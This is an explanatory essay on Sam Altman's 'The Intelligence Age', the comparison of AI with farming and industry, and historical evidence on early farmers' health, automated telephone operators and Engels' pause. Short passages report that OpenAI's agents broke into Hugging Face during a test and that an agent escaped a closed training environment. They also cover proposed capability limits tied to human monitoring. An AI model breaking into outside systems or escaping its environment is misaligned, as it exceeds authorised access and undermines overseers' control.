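# Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and the idea of AI as the next historical epoch

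## What does "The Intelligence Age" argue, and how has Altman changed the comparison since?

*The Intelligence Age* is a short essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on a personal website on 23 September 2024. In it he places artificial intelligence (AI) in a sequence of historical ages named after a technology or a way of living: the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and now an Intelligence Age. He expects the new age to bring great prosperity. He also thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive within "a few thousand days".

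People draw expectations about AI from such a comparison. Farming and industry each changed how nearly everyone lived, and the descendants of those who went through industrialisation became far richer than their ancestors. If AI is a comparable change, it seems reasonable to expect something similar from it, including a hard transition that turns out well in the end. Otherwise, those expectations need some other support.

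When Altman published the essay, OpenAI had just released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and was raising more than $6 billion. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the timing perhaps the most interesting thing about the essay. He wondered whether Altman meant to reflect on o1, help close the funding round, get ahead of a backlash against the round's size, or coin a term. No public evidence settles the question. Altman's interest in being believed doesn't make his claims false, but it is relevant when he argues that AI needs more chips and electricity.

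### The argument

Altman begins by arguing that people can do far more than their ancestors could because of what each generation inherits from society, not because of genetic change. He describes society's infrastructure as "way smarter and more capable than any one of us". An engineer designing a bridge, for example, relies on mathematics, steelworks and building codes that no single person could recreate. Altman calls this inheritance scaffolding and describes society itself as a form of advanced intelligence.

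Altman presents AI as the next addition to the scaffolding. He expects so much of it because of the record of deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data. Deep learning worked, it improved predictably as it grew, and companies spent more and more on it. Researchers had found that when they train a language model with more data and computing power, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, with each tenfold increase in computing power removing a roughly constant fraction of the error. A company can therefore estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to build it.

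Altman also infers from the curve that AI will keep getting better at helping people with hard problems. The curve alone does not guarantee this, since we can't tell from a given drop in prediction error which new abilities will come with it. Altman concedes that many details remain, but thinks "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge". In 2024 his inference went well beyond the evidence, though events since then have supplied a good part of what was missing.

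Another weakness is harder to fix, because Altman describes AI in two different ways. Sometimes it is a tool that people use to add to scaffolding they still build themselves. Elsewhere AI does part of the building, and he expects systems good enough to help design their own successors and advance science "across the board". If AI is only a tool, even a very good one, it belongs with the printing press and the computer, neither of which has an age in Altman's list. It would plausibly deserve its own age only if it changed where new ideas come from.

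Altman covers the history in one sentence, which credits technology with moving people out of the Stone Age, first into farming and later into industry. He says the path to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute [computing power], energy, and human will".

Altman first argues that AI will help people solve problems and live better. He then places it after farming and industry in a list of historical ages, without arguing that it belongs there. The list also makes an age of AI seem like the natural next step, because it implies that technology has carried humanity forward before and needs only the right materials to do so again. Scholars call the general view behind such reasoning technological determinism, which holds that technology drives social change along a path that politics and choice do little to alter. Altman is not a thorough determinist, since he counts human will among the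 things the next age requires, though he seems to mean mostly the will to build.

Altman doesn't explain how the earlier transitions happened. Farming arose separately in several parts of the world and took thousands of years to spread. Industrialization began in one corner of Europe and reached other continents within a few generations. Projecting the sequence forward requires knowing why each transition happened when and where it did. If laws, trade, conquest or luck were among the causes, the next transition needs more than compute and energy.

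Altman warns of "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and expects significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", though he does not fear that people will run out of things to do. He also grants that wealth does not guarantee happiness, since there are "plenty of miserable rich people". His most specific warning is that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a limited resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is to make computing power cheap and abundant, which OpenAI was also raising money to do. This is a sensible remedy for scarcity, but it would do less about unequal ownership, because a few companies can own an abundant resource.

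The risks Altman names in 2024 all come from people fighting over chips, hoarding them, or losing work. He mentions none from the AI systems themselves, a danger he would list first two years later.

### "A few thousand days"

The essay's best-known line reads in part: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Morris (2024) used the phrase in a Fortune headline the next day, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. Counting in days makes the forecast sound close. Two thousand days from the essay's publication end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. If "a few" can mean five thousand, the period extends to June 2038. By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed, which is 40% of two thousand days and a little over a quarter of three thousand.

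Altman wrote that superintelligence was "possible" in that time and that it might take longer, but he was confident of reaching it. The forecast therefore cannot be proved wrong in 2030 or 2032, because something may have been possible even if it did not happen. He also did not define superintelligence, which makes it harder to say when the forecast has come true.

Altman offered a better test in an interview beside the UN General Assembly, a few hours after publishing the essay. He complained about critics who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next token (a word or piece of a word). As Axios reported in *Sam Altman* (2024), he asked whether anyone would still want that debate once AI "can start to prove unproven mathematical theorems". OpenAI says its AI can now do this. In September 2026, the company announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem,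 a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and Altman pointed to the result at the UN that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

At DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, on 29 September 2026, Altman announced that the company had reached its goal of an "AI research intern", as Constantin (2026) reported in *'We now have an AI research intern'*. This bears directly on the stronger half of the 2024 argument, in which AI helps to build the next AI, and the announcement came before half of even the shortest period had passed. The word "intern" implies a level below the best human researcher, so this is not superintelligence.

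### Several ages or one curve?

Altman had made a different version of this comparison in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which presented AI as a fourth great technological revolution, after the agricultural, industrial and computational ones. By 2024 he had dropped the computational revolution. The omission is unfortunate, because computers are the technology most closely related to AI, and economists can study the computational revolution more closely than the other two.

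In 2025 Altman returned to the subject with a different picture in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he announces that "the takeoff has started". In this literature, a singularity is a point past which technological progress becomes too fast for people to foresee, and Altman argues that living through one will feel manageable. He also partly explains what held people back, which the earlier essay did not. Intelligence and energy, which he defines as ideas and the ability to make them happen, "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress for a long time". He writes that if both were abundant, and governance were good (a condition he adds in brackets), people could in theory have anything else.

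The new picture does not fit easily with the old one, because ages have boundaries, and life on one side of a boundary differs in kind from life on the other. Altman now describes a long exponential climb that looks vertical to someone facing forward and flat to someone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". This is correct for a true exponential. If a quantity grows as e^(gt), with a constant rate g, it multiplies by e^(gT) over any period of length T, whatever the starting date, so the curve looks the same from every point. That also means no point marks the start of an age, and "Intelligence Age" is only a label for the period people now happen to live in.

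Altman also doesn't assume a constant rate of progress. In the same essay he imagines AI compressing ten years of research into one year, or one month, and robots that build more robots, and he remarks that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". Calling AI a new age requires that kind of change in rate. He wants to reassure readers that people have been through this before, but also to tell them that the 2030s may be unlike any earlier time. Both may be true of different things. Family life could stay much the same while research speeds up enormously, and Altman suggests this himself when he describes people who still love their families and swim in lakes. But continuity in family life is not evidence about how research will change.

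Altman has also made a more modest comparison, likening AI to the transistor rather than to the internet, the popular comparison. In remarks reported by News From The States, he said the transistor, an electronic component invented in the 1940s and used inside other products, "became part of, kind of, everything pretty quickly". Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has made larger comparisons. According to OpenAI's summary of a forum event, he described AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the economy and prompts further inventions, and likened it to the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions, though faster. These precedents differ greatly in scale, so someone who expects a change the size of the internet should plan quite differently from someone who expects one the size of farming.

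### From prosperity to power

OpenAI adopted the phrase for a policy paper in April 2026, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which offered ideas on taxes and the working day (Fortune, 2026). In August it gave a blog the same name. That choice has limited significance, since Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog changed its name to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation. Dean Ball's use of history on the blog is more interesting. He writes for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but states that the views are his own, not the company's.

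Ball argues that AI could weaken the public's political power. In his account, rulers have always needed many people to cooperate: soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state, and workers whose wages and output are taxed. That need gave ordinary people bargaining power, and modern states grew out of the bargaining. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and revenue comes from data centres, the state no longer needs to bargain, and the public may lose its political influence even if elections continue.

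Altman's 2024 essay treats earlier transitions as a reason for confidence. Ball argues instead that they went tolerably well because the powerful depended on human labour, a dependence that AI might remove. Altman's remedy against an AI for the rich, cheap and abundant computing power, would not restore it. Ball's worry is partly speculative, since no state yet runs without its people, and he does not say how much automation would end that dependence. But any argument from precedent has to address the possibility that the next transition may lack this condition. Ball also uses the Industrial Revolution more carefully than Altman did, expecting AI to change the structure of firms much as the railways helped to produce the modern managerial corporation.

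### A Renaissance or an Industrial Revolution

By September 2026 Altman sounded more worried. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he told Axios (2026). That summer, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 23 September, two years to the day after the essay, Altman addressed the UN Security Council. He began by saying "We have a choice in front of us", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). AI could resemble "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or an industrial revolution "of upheaval and disarray". The two main dangers he named were losing control of the future to AI and the concentration of power in too few hands. Stanciuc reports him as arguing that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether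 people put it at 10% or at 0.1%. He asked for common standards for testing AI systems and keeping them under human oversight. The prospect of AI taking part in developing AI had excited him in 2024 and 2025, but he now urged great caution about it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech.

Six days later, at DevDay, Altman repeated the contrast more bluntly. CNN Chile's *CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* reports, in Spanish, that he finds the usual talk of a new Industrial Revolution rather unpleasant. He said AI at its best should give people more power and better creative tools, not make them cogs in a machine.

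Altman's use of the Industrial Revolution has changed. In 2024 he presented it as a step in human progress, and in 2025 he cited the way jobs changed after it as grounds for optimism. By 2026 it was the outcome to avoid. He also no longer described technology as taking humanity somewhere in particular, and said instead that people have to choose. This improves on the essay's one sentence of history because it recognizes that the same technology can lead to different societies. It also shows that the comparison settles little by itself. The day before Altman spoke, President Trump had told the UN that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as ABC News reports, and concluded that the United States should reject global regulation.

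Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argues in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* (2026) that Altman has the history backwards. The Renaissance produced great art but did little for most people. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than it had in 1475. Mass prosperity came later, with industry. Around 1800, one English child in three died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 today, and life expectancy has since doubled. Koopman attributes the difference to who held power. Renaissance artists and inventors depended on patrons, who spent on their own palaces and chapels, whereas industrial society let ordinary people innovate. For example, Leonardo drew flying machines at a prince's court, but it was the Wright brothers, two bicycle mechanics from Ohio, who built one four centuries later. Koopman thinks the rules Altman wants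 would bring patronage back, with today's AI companies and a large bureaucracy as the patrons.

Koopman is mostly right about material progress, and his point applies especially to Altman, who had called massive prosperity "a defining characteristic" of the Intelligence Age. A period in which builders' wages bought less and less food is a strange model for that. The wage figure makes Koopman's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because English wages were unusually high in the late fifteenth century, after plague had made labour scarce. A more serious problem is that Koopman compares 1800 with the present, while Altman's "upheaval and disarray" refers to living through the revolution. Two centuries of improvement can follow a revolution that was miserable for many who lived through it, so both men could be right about the past.

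Altman and Koopman also disagree about policy. According to Stanciuc, Altman told the Council that standards should not entrench established companies and should leave room for developers of both open and closed models. Koopman does not believe such rules would have that effect. His suspicion is reasonable, given who is proposing the rules, but the example of the Medici cannot show whether a testing standard for AI would shut out small firms. That depends on what the standard requires and what it costs to meet.

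### Limits on superintelligence

Altman went further on 30 November 2026, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. It says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and also that there is reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the signatories would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and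 that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

OpenAI proposes perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The steady fall of this same prediction error gave Altman his confidence in 2024. Developers can measure perplexity easily, but it describes only the model, while the proposed limit is relative to people. OpenAI would still have to say how large an advantage over people a given score represents.

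Constantin notes that OpenAI's statement leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, and what would happen if a company broke the rules. OpenAI says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Stephen Downes (2026), in a blog comment with the same title as the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is about right as a description of what would bind anyone today, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a rule that makes each advance wait for proof of safeguards could slow development a great deal even if it sets no final limit.

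Still, the statement differs considerably from *The Intelligence Age*. *The Intelligence Age* argued that progress needed materials and resolve, and that the remaining problems would be solved along the way. Under the statement, developers have to stop at intervals and show that it is safe to continue. Altman remained optimistic. On 1 December, the day after the statement appeared, he told an Amazon conference in Las Vegas that AI was fuelling a "new renaissance" and that its acceleration would continue through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In September he had described the renaissance as only one of two possible futures.

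## Is history a sequence of ages made by technology?

People have named periods after materials since antiquity. Around 700 BC the Greek poet Hesiod described ages of gold, silver, bronze and iron, with an age of heroes before the iron age. He presented the sequence mostly as a decline. The modern scheme began as a way to arrange a museum. In 1816 Christian Jürgensen Thomsen took charge of Denmark's collection of antiquities, most of which no one could date. To order them, he looked at which objects had been found together. The oldest deposits held stone tools and no metal, and later ones held bronze but no iron, which gave him a Stone, a Bronze and an Iron Age. Thomsen did not invent the terms, as the Linda Hall Library points out, but he was the first to classify a museum's collection by them, and his 1836 guidebook made them widely known.

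Thomsen's scheme puts objects in chronological order. It does not explain why people started using bronze, or imply that bronze changed how most of them lived. The three ages are also of little use in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and archaeologists of the Americas use a different set of periods.

Other schemes sort societies by how people make a living. Adam Smith lectured in the 1760s on stages of hunting, herding, farming and commerce. In the 1930s the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe called the beginning of farming the Neolithic Revolution, by analogy with the Industrial Revolution.

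Altman's list of ages mixes several criteria. The Stone Age is named for a material, the Agricultural Age for a source of food, the Industrial Age for a way of making goods, and the Intelligence Age for a mental ability. As a result, the ages overlap. The first farmers used stone tools, and archaeologists call their period the Neolithic, or New Stone Age.

None of this matters much if Altman only means that life has changed a great deal. But if he means the list to predict the next age, its members must all have been chosen by one rule. Naming ages for materials might make the one after iron plastic or silicon, while by food source we are still in the age of farming. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* offers a single rule by naming each age after the technology most fundamental to production: tools, then farming, then engines. It proposes AI as the best candidate for the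 next age because AI could do for mental work what engines did for physical work. This gives the list a consistent basis, but a defender of Altman still needs evidence from outside the list that AI will become as basic to production as farming or engines.

### Progress in one direction

In September 2024, days after the essay appeared, Hallam Stevens, a professor of interdisciplinary studies at James Cook University, criticised its account of history in The Conversation. Stevens objects to "a story of unmitigated progress heading in a single direction" and finds an early version of it in Charles Babbage, the English mathematician. In the 1820s Babbage saw steam engines taking over physical labour and began to imagine similar machines for mental labour. He never built his "analytical engine", but the idea that human achievement would culminate in mechanised thought persisted after his death.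 Stevens adds that modern medicine, transport and communication also harmed some people, as well as animals and ecosystems, which Altman leaves out.

The comparison with Babbage does little to weaken Altman's argument. Babbage was right that machines could perform mental labour, though they arrived about a century after he planned his. Stevens's view that deep learning works only for a limited set of problems is outdated, since OpenAI's models have gone on to produce new mathematics. His objection to Altman's history is stronger. Altman observes that people can do far more than their ancestors could and quickly concludes that they live better, which is a separate claim.

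Societies have also sometimes lost what they had gained. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026), an analysis of 132 ancient genomes from a tomb at Bury, near Paris, examines a decline around 3000 BC, when farming populations shrank across north-western Europe and people stopped building megaliths, or large stone monuments. In Scandinavia the farming communities disappeared, and people with ancestry from the eastern steppe took their place. At Bury, the people who used the tomb after a long gap were largely unrelated to those who had used it before, and many of their ancestors were farmers from further south. A history of ages would record that farming survived around Paris but miss that the local farmers mostly did not.

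### Determinism and failed forecasts

Critics also object to the technological determinism in Altman's one-sentence history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and only partly about the technology. They count Altman among the "strong transformationalists", who regard the transformation as certain, citing his 2021 essay, which called the coming future "unstoppable".

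Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal output to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who believes that growth under competition always levels off, underestimated growth instead. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%.

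Both men fitted a curve to the past and assumed it would continue, but very different curves can fit the same past. Growth that levels off follows an S-curve, such as L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L·e^(k(t−m)), an ordinary exponential, so we cannot tell from early data whether there is a ceiling or where it lies. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting a technological singularity, accepts that each technology levels off but argues that another with a steeper curve always follows, which the data neither confirm nor rule out.

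Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who thinks human-level AI is near has to defend three assumptions: that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. But Altman's forecast requires only that current methods keep improving for some years, and his evidence for that is the recent record of deep learning. The forecast could be right even if his account of the Stone Age is entirely wrong.

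Their other warning is harder to answer. Companies and governments that believe advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and the race itself may make it inevitable. In that case, people's beliefs would have caused much of what a determinist attributes to technology. Altman's more recent talk of a choice between a renaissance and an industrial revolution allows for beliefs to have this influence, which his earlier word "unstoppable" did not.

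### How long farming took

Scholars usually name an age long after it began, but OpenAI named this one in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* explains that the company showed its first television advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl partly to mark "the global start of what Sam has called the Intelligence Age".

Farming began too gradually for its start to be dated to a single day. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* gives a chronology for South Asia, where the earliest evidence of crops, from Mehrgarh in what is now Pakistan, is about 8,500 years old. The earliest evidence of domesticated animals, from Bagor in Rajasthan, is about 1,900 years younger. Farming and herding had become the main way of getting food in the fertile north by 4,000 years ago, but took longer in the south, where climate and terrain were less favourable. So some 4,500 years, or about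 180 generations, separate the first known crops from a mainly agricultural north, and foragers and farmers shared the subcontinent throughout that time.

AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies did, and their slowness is no evidence that it won't. But we can infer little from a technology's first appearance about when most people will depend on it, or who will first, so naming an age after it in advance is a forecast.

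### Early farmers' health

Many early farmers' skeletons suggest that farming did not make people better off. In the 1980s researchers found that adults generally became shorter after the transition to farming and showed more signs of bone disease. Later work has largely confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which attributes the change to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the infections that spread in settled villages. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. There are exceptions, including some places where people took up wet-rice farming. In the Nile Basin, the share of people with enamel hypoplasia, a tooth defect that forms when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth, rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began, according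 to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*.

In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe. They found that growth was impaired after people took up farming and gradually recovered over the next 6,000 years.

Researchers dispute how much of the fall in height reflects health, and part of it may be due to ancestry. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA and finds that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply at the transition to farming. Europe's early farmers descended largely from migrants, so their shorter skeletons do not necessarily mean that they ate less as children. But when other researchers compared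 bones and DNA from the same 167 prehistoric Europeans, the early farmers were still shorter than their genes predicted, so ancestry does not explain the whole fall.

Another possibility is that farming shifted the body's energy from growth to reproduction. Early farmers in the central Mediterranean had children at shorter intervals, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that this may have contributed to their smaller bodies. Short stature would then be a side effect of population growth, though disease could also have contributed.

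A deeper problem, which archaeologists call the Osteological Paradox after a 1992 paper, affects bone and tooth evidence everywhere. A lesion takes time to form in bone, so a skeleton with one belonged to someone who survived the illness for a while. A skeleton without lesions may have belonged to a healthy person or to someone who died before the bone could react. A cemetery also holds the people who died at each age, who were probably frailer than those who lived on. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Optimism to Opportunity* that many researchers mention the paradox and then interpret skeletons as they did before.

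Lesions are still informative. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest, in which people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that such lesions in living people predict measures of immune function in adulthood.

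Early farmers in Europe, then, probably grew up under some strain that their ancestry does not explain. Evidence from the rest of the world suggests the same but is weaker. This is enough to show that a new age does not necessarily improve life for the people who enter it, or for their great-grandchildren.

### Motive and truth

Steven Levy objected in Wired that the essay neglects human behaviour and serves OpenAI's fundraising. Karpf (2024), a media scholar at George Washington University, pressed the fundraising objection hardest. He argued in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* that OpenAI's main product was stories, and that Silicon Valley had told similar ones about dot-coms, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, doubted that the essay was written to attract investors, because OpenAI already had more willing investors than it needed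 and was reportedly asking each for at least $250 million.

Whichever is right, Altman's motive matters only where readers have to take his word for something, such as what he has seen inside OpenAI. They can check his other claims themselves. Karpf had no shares to sell, but he was still wrong to suggest in October 2024 that the technology seemed to have reached a plateau. His dot-com example also counts against him, since many of those companies failed and the internet still became part of everyday life.

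The complaint about human behaviour does bear on whether Altman's forecast is true. He expects AI to help fix the climate, but people would still have to agree on what to build, who pays and what to give up. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) notes that promoters made similar forecasts for steam power, electricity, cars, telephones, television and the internet. Each changed the world, but none solved its stubborn problems as they had predicted. Promises of this kind have a poor record, and better technology alone is not enough to change that, because many of those problems persist for political reasons.

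### What AI would have to do

Altman's defenders can grant most of these objections and still keep a short list of ages. The list only has to pick out the few changes after which nearly everyone lived differently, so it doesn't need sharp boundaries or steady improvement. The end of foraging qualifies, however long it took and however it affected people's teeth, because everyone once lived that way and almost nobody does now. Industry altered life on a similar scale. This is a good reply, but it sets a demanding standard for AI, which would also have to change how nearly everyone lives.

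*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) gives steam power, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples of general-purpose technologies since 1770, but reserves the term "production revolution" for the two most extreme cases, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. By this demanding standard, Altman was right to leave computers out of his 2024 list, although he did not give the reason.

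They judge a change by whether anyone could undo it, how much of life it affects, and how large it is. Nuclear weapons changed warfare permanently but had little effect on most other activities. Electricity affected nearly every part of life, and abolishing it now would probably kill a great many people. But it did not by itself transform civilisation as farming did, or change the long-run trends in human welfare as industrialisation did. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity without starting a new historical age.

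To deserve an age of its own, AI would probably have to perform most of the tasks people are now paid to do, or automate enough of science to speed it up on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think either is plausible without a machine that fully matches a human mind. OpenAI's "research intern" is a step towards automated science, whereas a chatbot in every office would only make AI comparable to electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology is known to have caused a production revolution. Past ones came from clusters of inventions, perhaps together with social changes. AI might be a partial exception, because one set of methods already yields many technologies, from language software to robots.

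Politics would still shape the outcome. For example, AI has made mass surveillance affordable, but in their view, whether authoritarian governments use it to end dissent for good depends more on politics than on technology.

Farming also shows that a large change does not always make people better off. It greatly changed the size of the population and how people lived, but judged by the height of adults in central Europe, it would have looked like a setback for thousands of years. AI could likewise begin a new age by taking over most work or most research, but Altman would still need separate evidence that people will be better off.

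## Did earlier transitions bring the prosperity and jobs that the essay expects?

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman predicts that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". He does not fear that people will run out of things to do, though he allows that their work may not look like "real jobs" to us. His historical evidence is a single trade, lamplighting. He writes that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter", and that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He expects the world of a century from now to seem just as rich to us.

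The passage compares people who live about a hundred years apart. An office worker in 2024 has no reason to envy a man who lit gas lamps in 1900. The blog post *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong* objects that most people dislike their work, and its author bets that some of them would much rather light lamps. Perhaps so, but the more serious problem is that Altman leaves out the lamplighters who lost their jobs in the 1920s. He discusses only their great-grandchildren, who may have prospered even if the lamplighters did not.

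### Lamplighters and telephone operators

New York got its first electric street lights in 1880, but thirteen years later it still had only 1,500 of them, against 26,500 gas lamps, according to the University of Vermont's *Early Arc Lights*. The bigger change for lamplighters came in 1904, when engineers began to control the lights from substations. Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* quotes a journalist who recalled in 1924 that lighting a gas lamp had taken a "deft twist" of the hand, and that a man who mastered it could support a family and send his eldest boy to high school. By 1924, the journalist wrote, the boy could do the lighting himself without missing school.

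Some lamplighters resisted the switch to electric light. New York's went on strike in April 1907 and left 25,000 gaslights dark, as the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey recounts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*. Lamplighters in Verviers, Belgium, smashed the new electric lamps. *Lamplighters Gone*, a newspaper report from 1929, describes New York's last two gas lamplighters giving up their poles and looking for other jobs. Their trade had once employed more than 500 men and had its own union.

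Altman is right about the pace, since 49 years passed between the first electric street light and the last lamplighter. Many lamplighters could have retired in that time. But about 40,000 gas lamps disappeared in the last dozen or so of those years, and a young man who joined the trade in 1907 would still have been of working age at the end.

Telephone operators were numerous enough for economists to trace what happened to them after their work was automated. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in the United States were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches and gave customers telephones with dials. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied more than 2,800 towns and cities with at most 100,000 people,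 of which 261 had switched by 1940. In places of that size AT&T usually converted every telephone at once, in a few minutes. Similar places also switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare each city before and after its switch with others that had not yet switched, allowing for larger cities' tendency to switch first.

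The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch to automatic exchanges. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall in later generations. Some became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and others served food, usually for less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers the exchanges no longer hired. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had dropped much, although the wage data are limited. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

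The women who already worked as operators did worse. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so researchers usually lose track of them between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators for ten years by using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had switched were less likely to be working a decade later, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older women in particular left the workforce.

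In a January 2025 podcast, Altman said "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). That was true of young women as a group in these cities, but much less so of the operators. The young women's success also depended on other employers wanting clerks at the time. Automating many occupations together would be a harder test of Altman's claim than automating one while the rest of the economy is hiring.

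### Engels' pause

Historians still dispute how workers fared in Britain's industrial revolution, when machines affected a whole economy. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the decades when output per worker grew much faster than real wages (wages adjusted for prices). He named it after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

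Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrial growth worked. New techniques made capital more profitable, so a larger share of income went to its owners. They invested much of it, and once Britain had built up enough capital for the new techniques, wages rose along with productivity.

The 46% is too high. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the calculation and got 39%, and newer data give almost the same answer. The 12% rise in wages comes from a series by Charles Feinstein. Allen's own revision of that series rises by 18%, one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf by 35%, and one by Gregory Clark by 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two more optimistic series. So wages probably did lag, but by less than the familiar comparison of 46%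 with 12% implies.

Crafts also disputes Allen's claim that workers' share of national income fell. That share is total wages divided by the value of output, wL/pY, or equivalently (w/p)/(Y/L), where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of output and p its average price. The calculation therefore requires dividing wages by the price of what the economy produced, but Allen had divided them by the cost of what workers bought, because good annual figures for output prices did not yet exist. The difference matters because cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent.

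Using output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. The share going to profits rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords. Workers roughly kept their share, but the total was growing slowly, and in 1820, after 50 years of industrialisation, their earnings bought only about 12% more than in 1770. Few readers of Altman's essay would call that prosperity. Crafts regards it as a good outcome, because in earlier centuries such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

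Robert Atkinson uses some of the same evidence to defend AI in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars held incomes down, and that productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, so there was little new output for anyone to capture. He also cites research that found large material gains after 1820.

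Atkinson is right that greedy factory owners are a poor explanation for most of the slow wage growth. But gains after 1820 don't rule out 50 lean years before then, and wages that stayed low because of a war still left workers with little to spend. Atkinson is also wrong to distrust the term "Engels' pause" on the grounds that Engels used it. Allen coined it in 2009, and Engels' politics would have no bearing on the wage data anyway.

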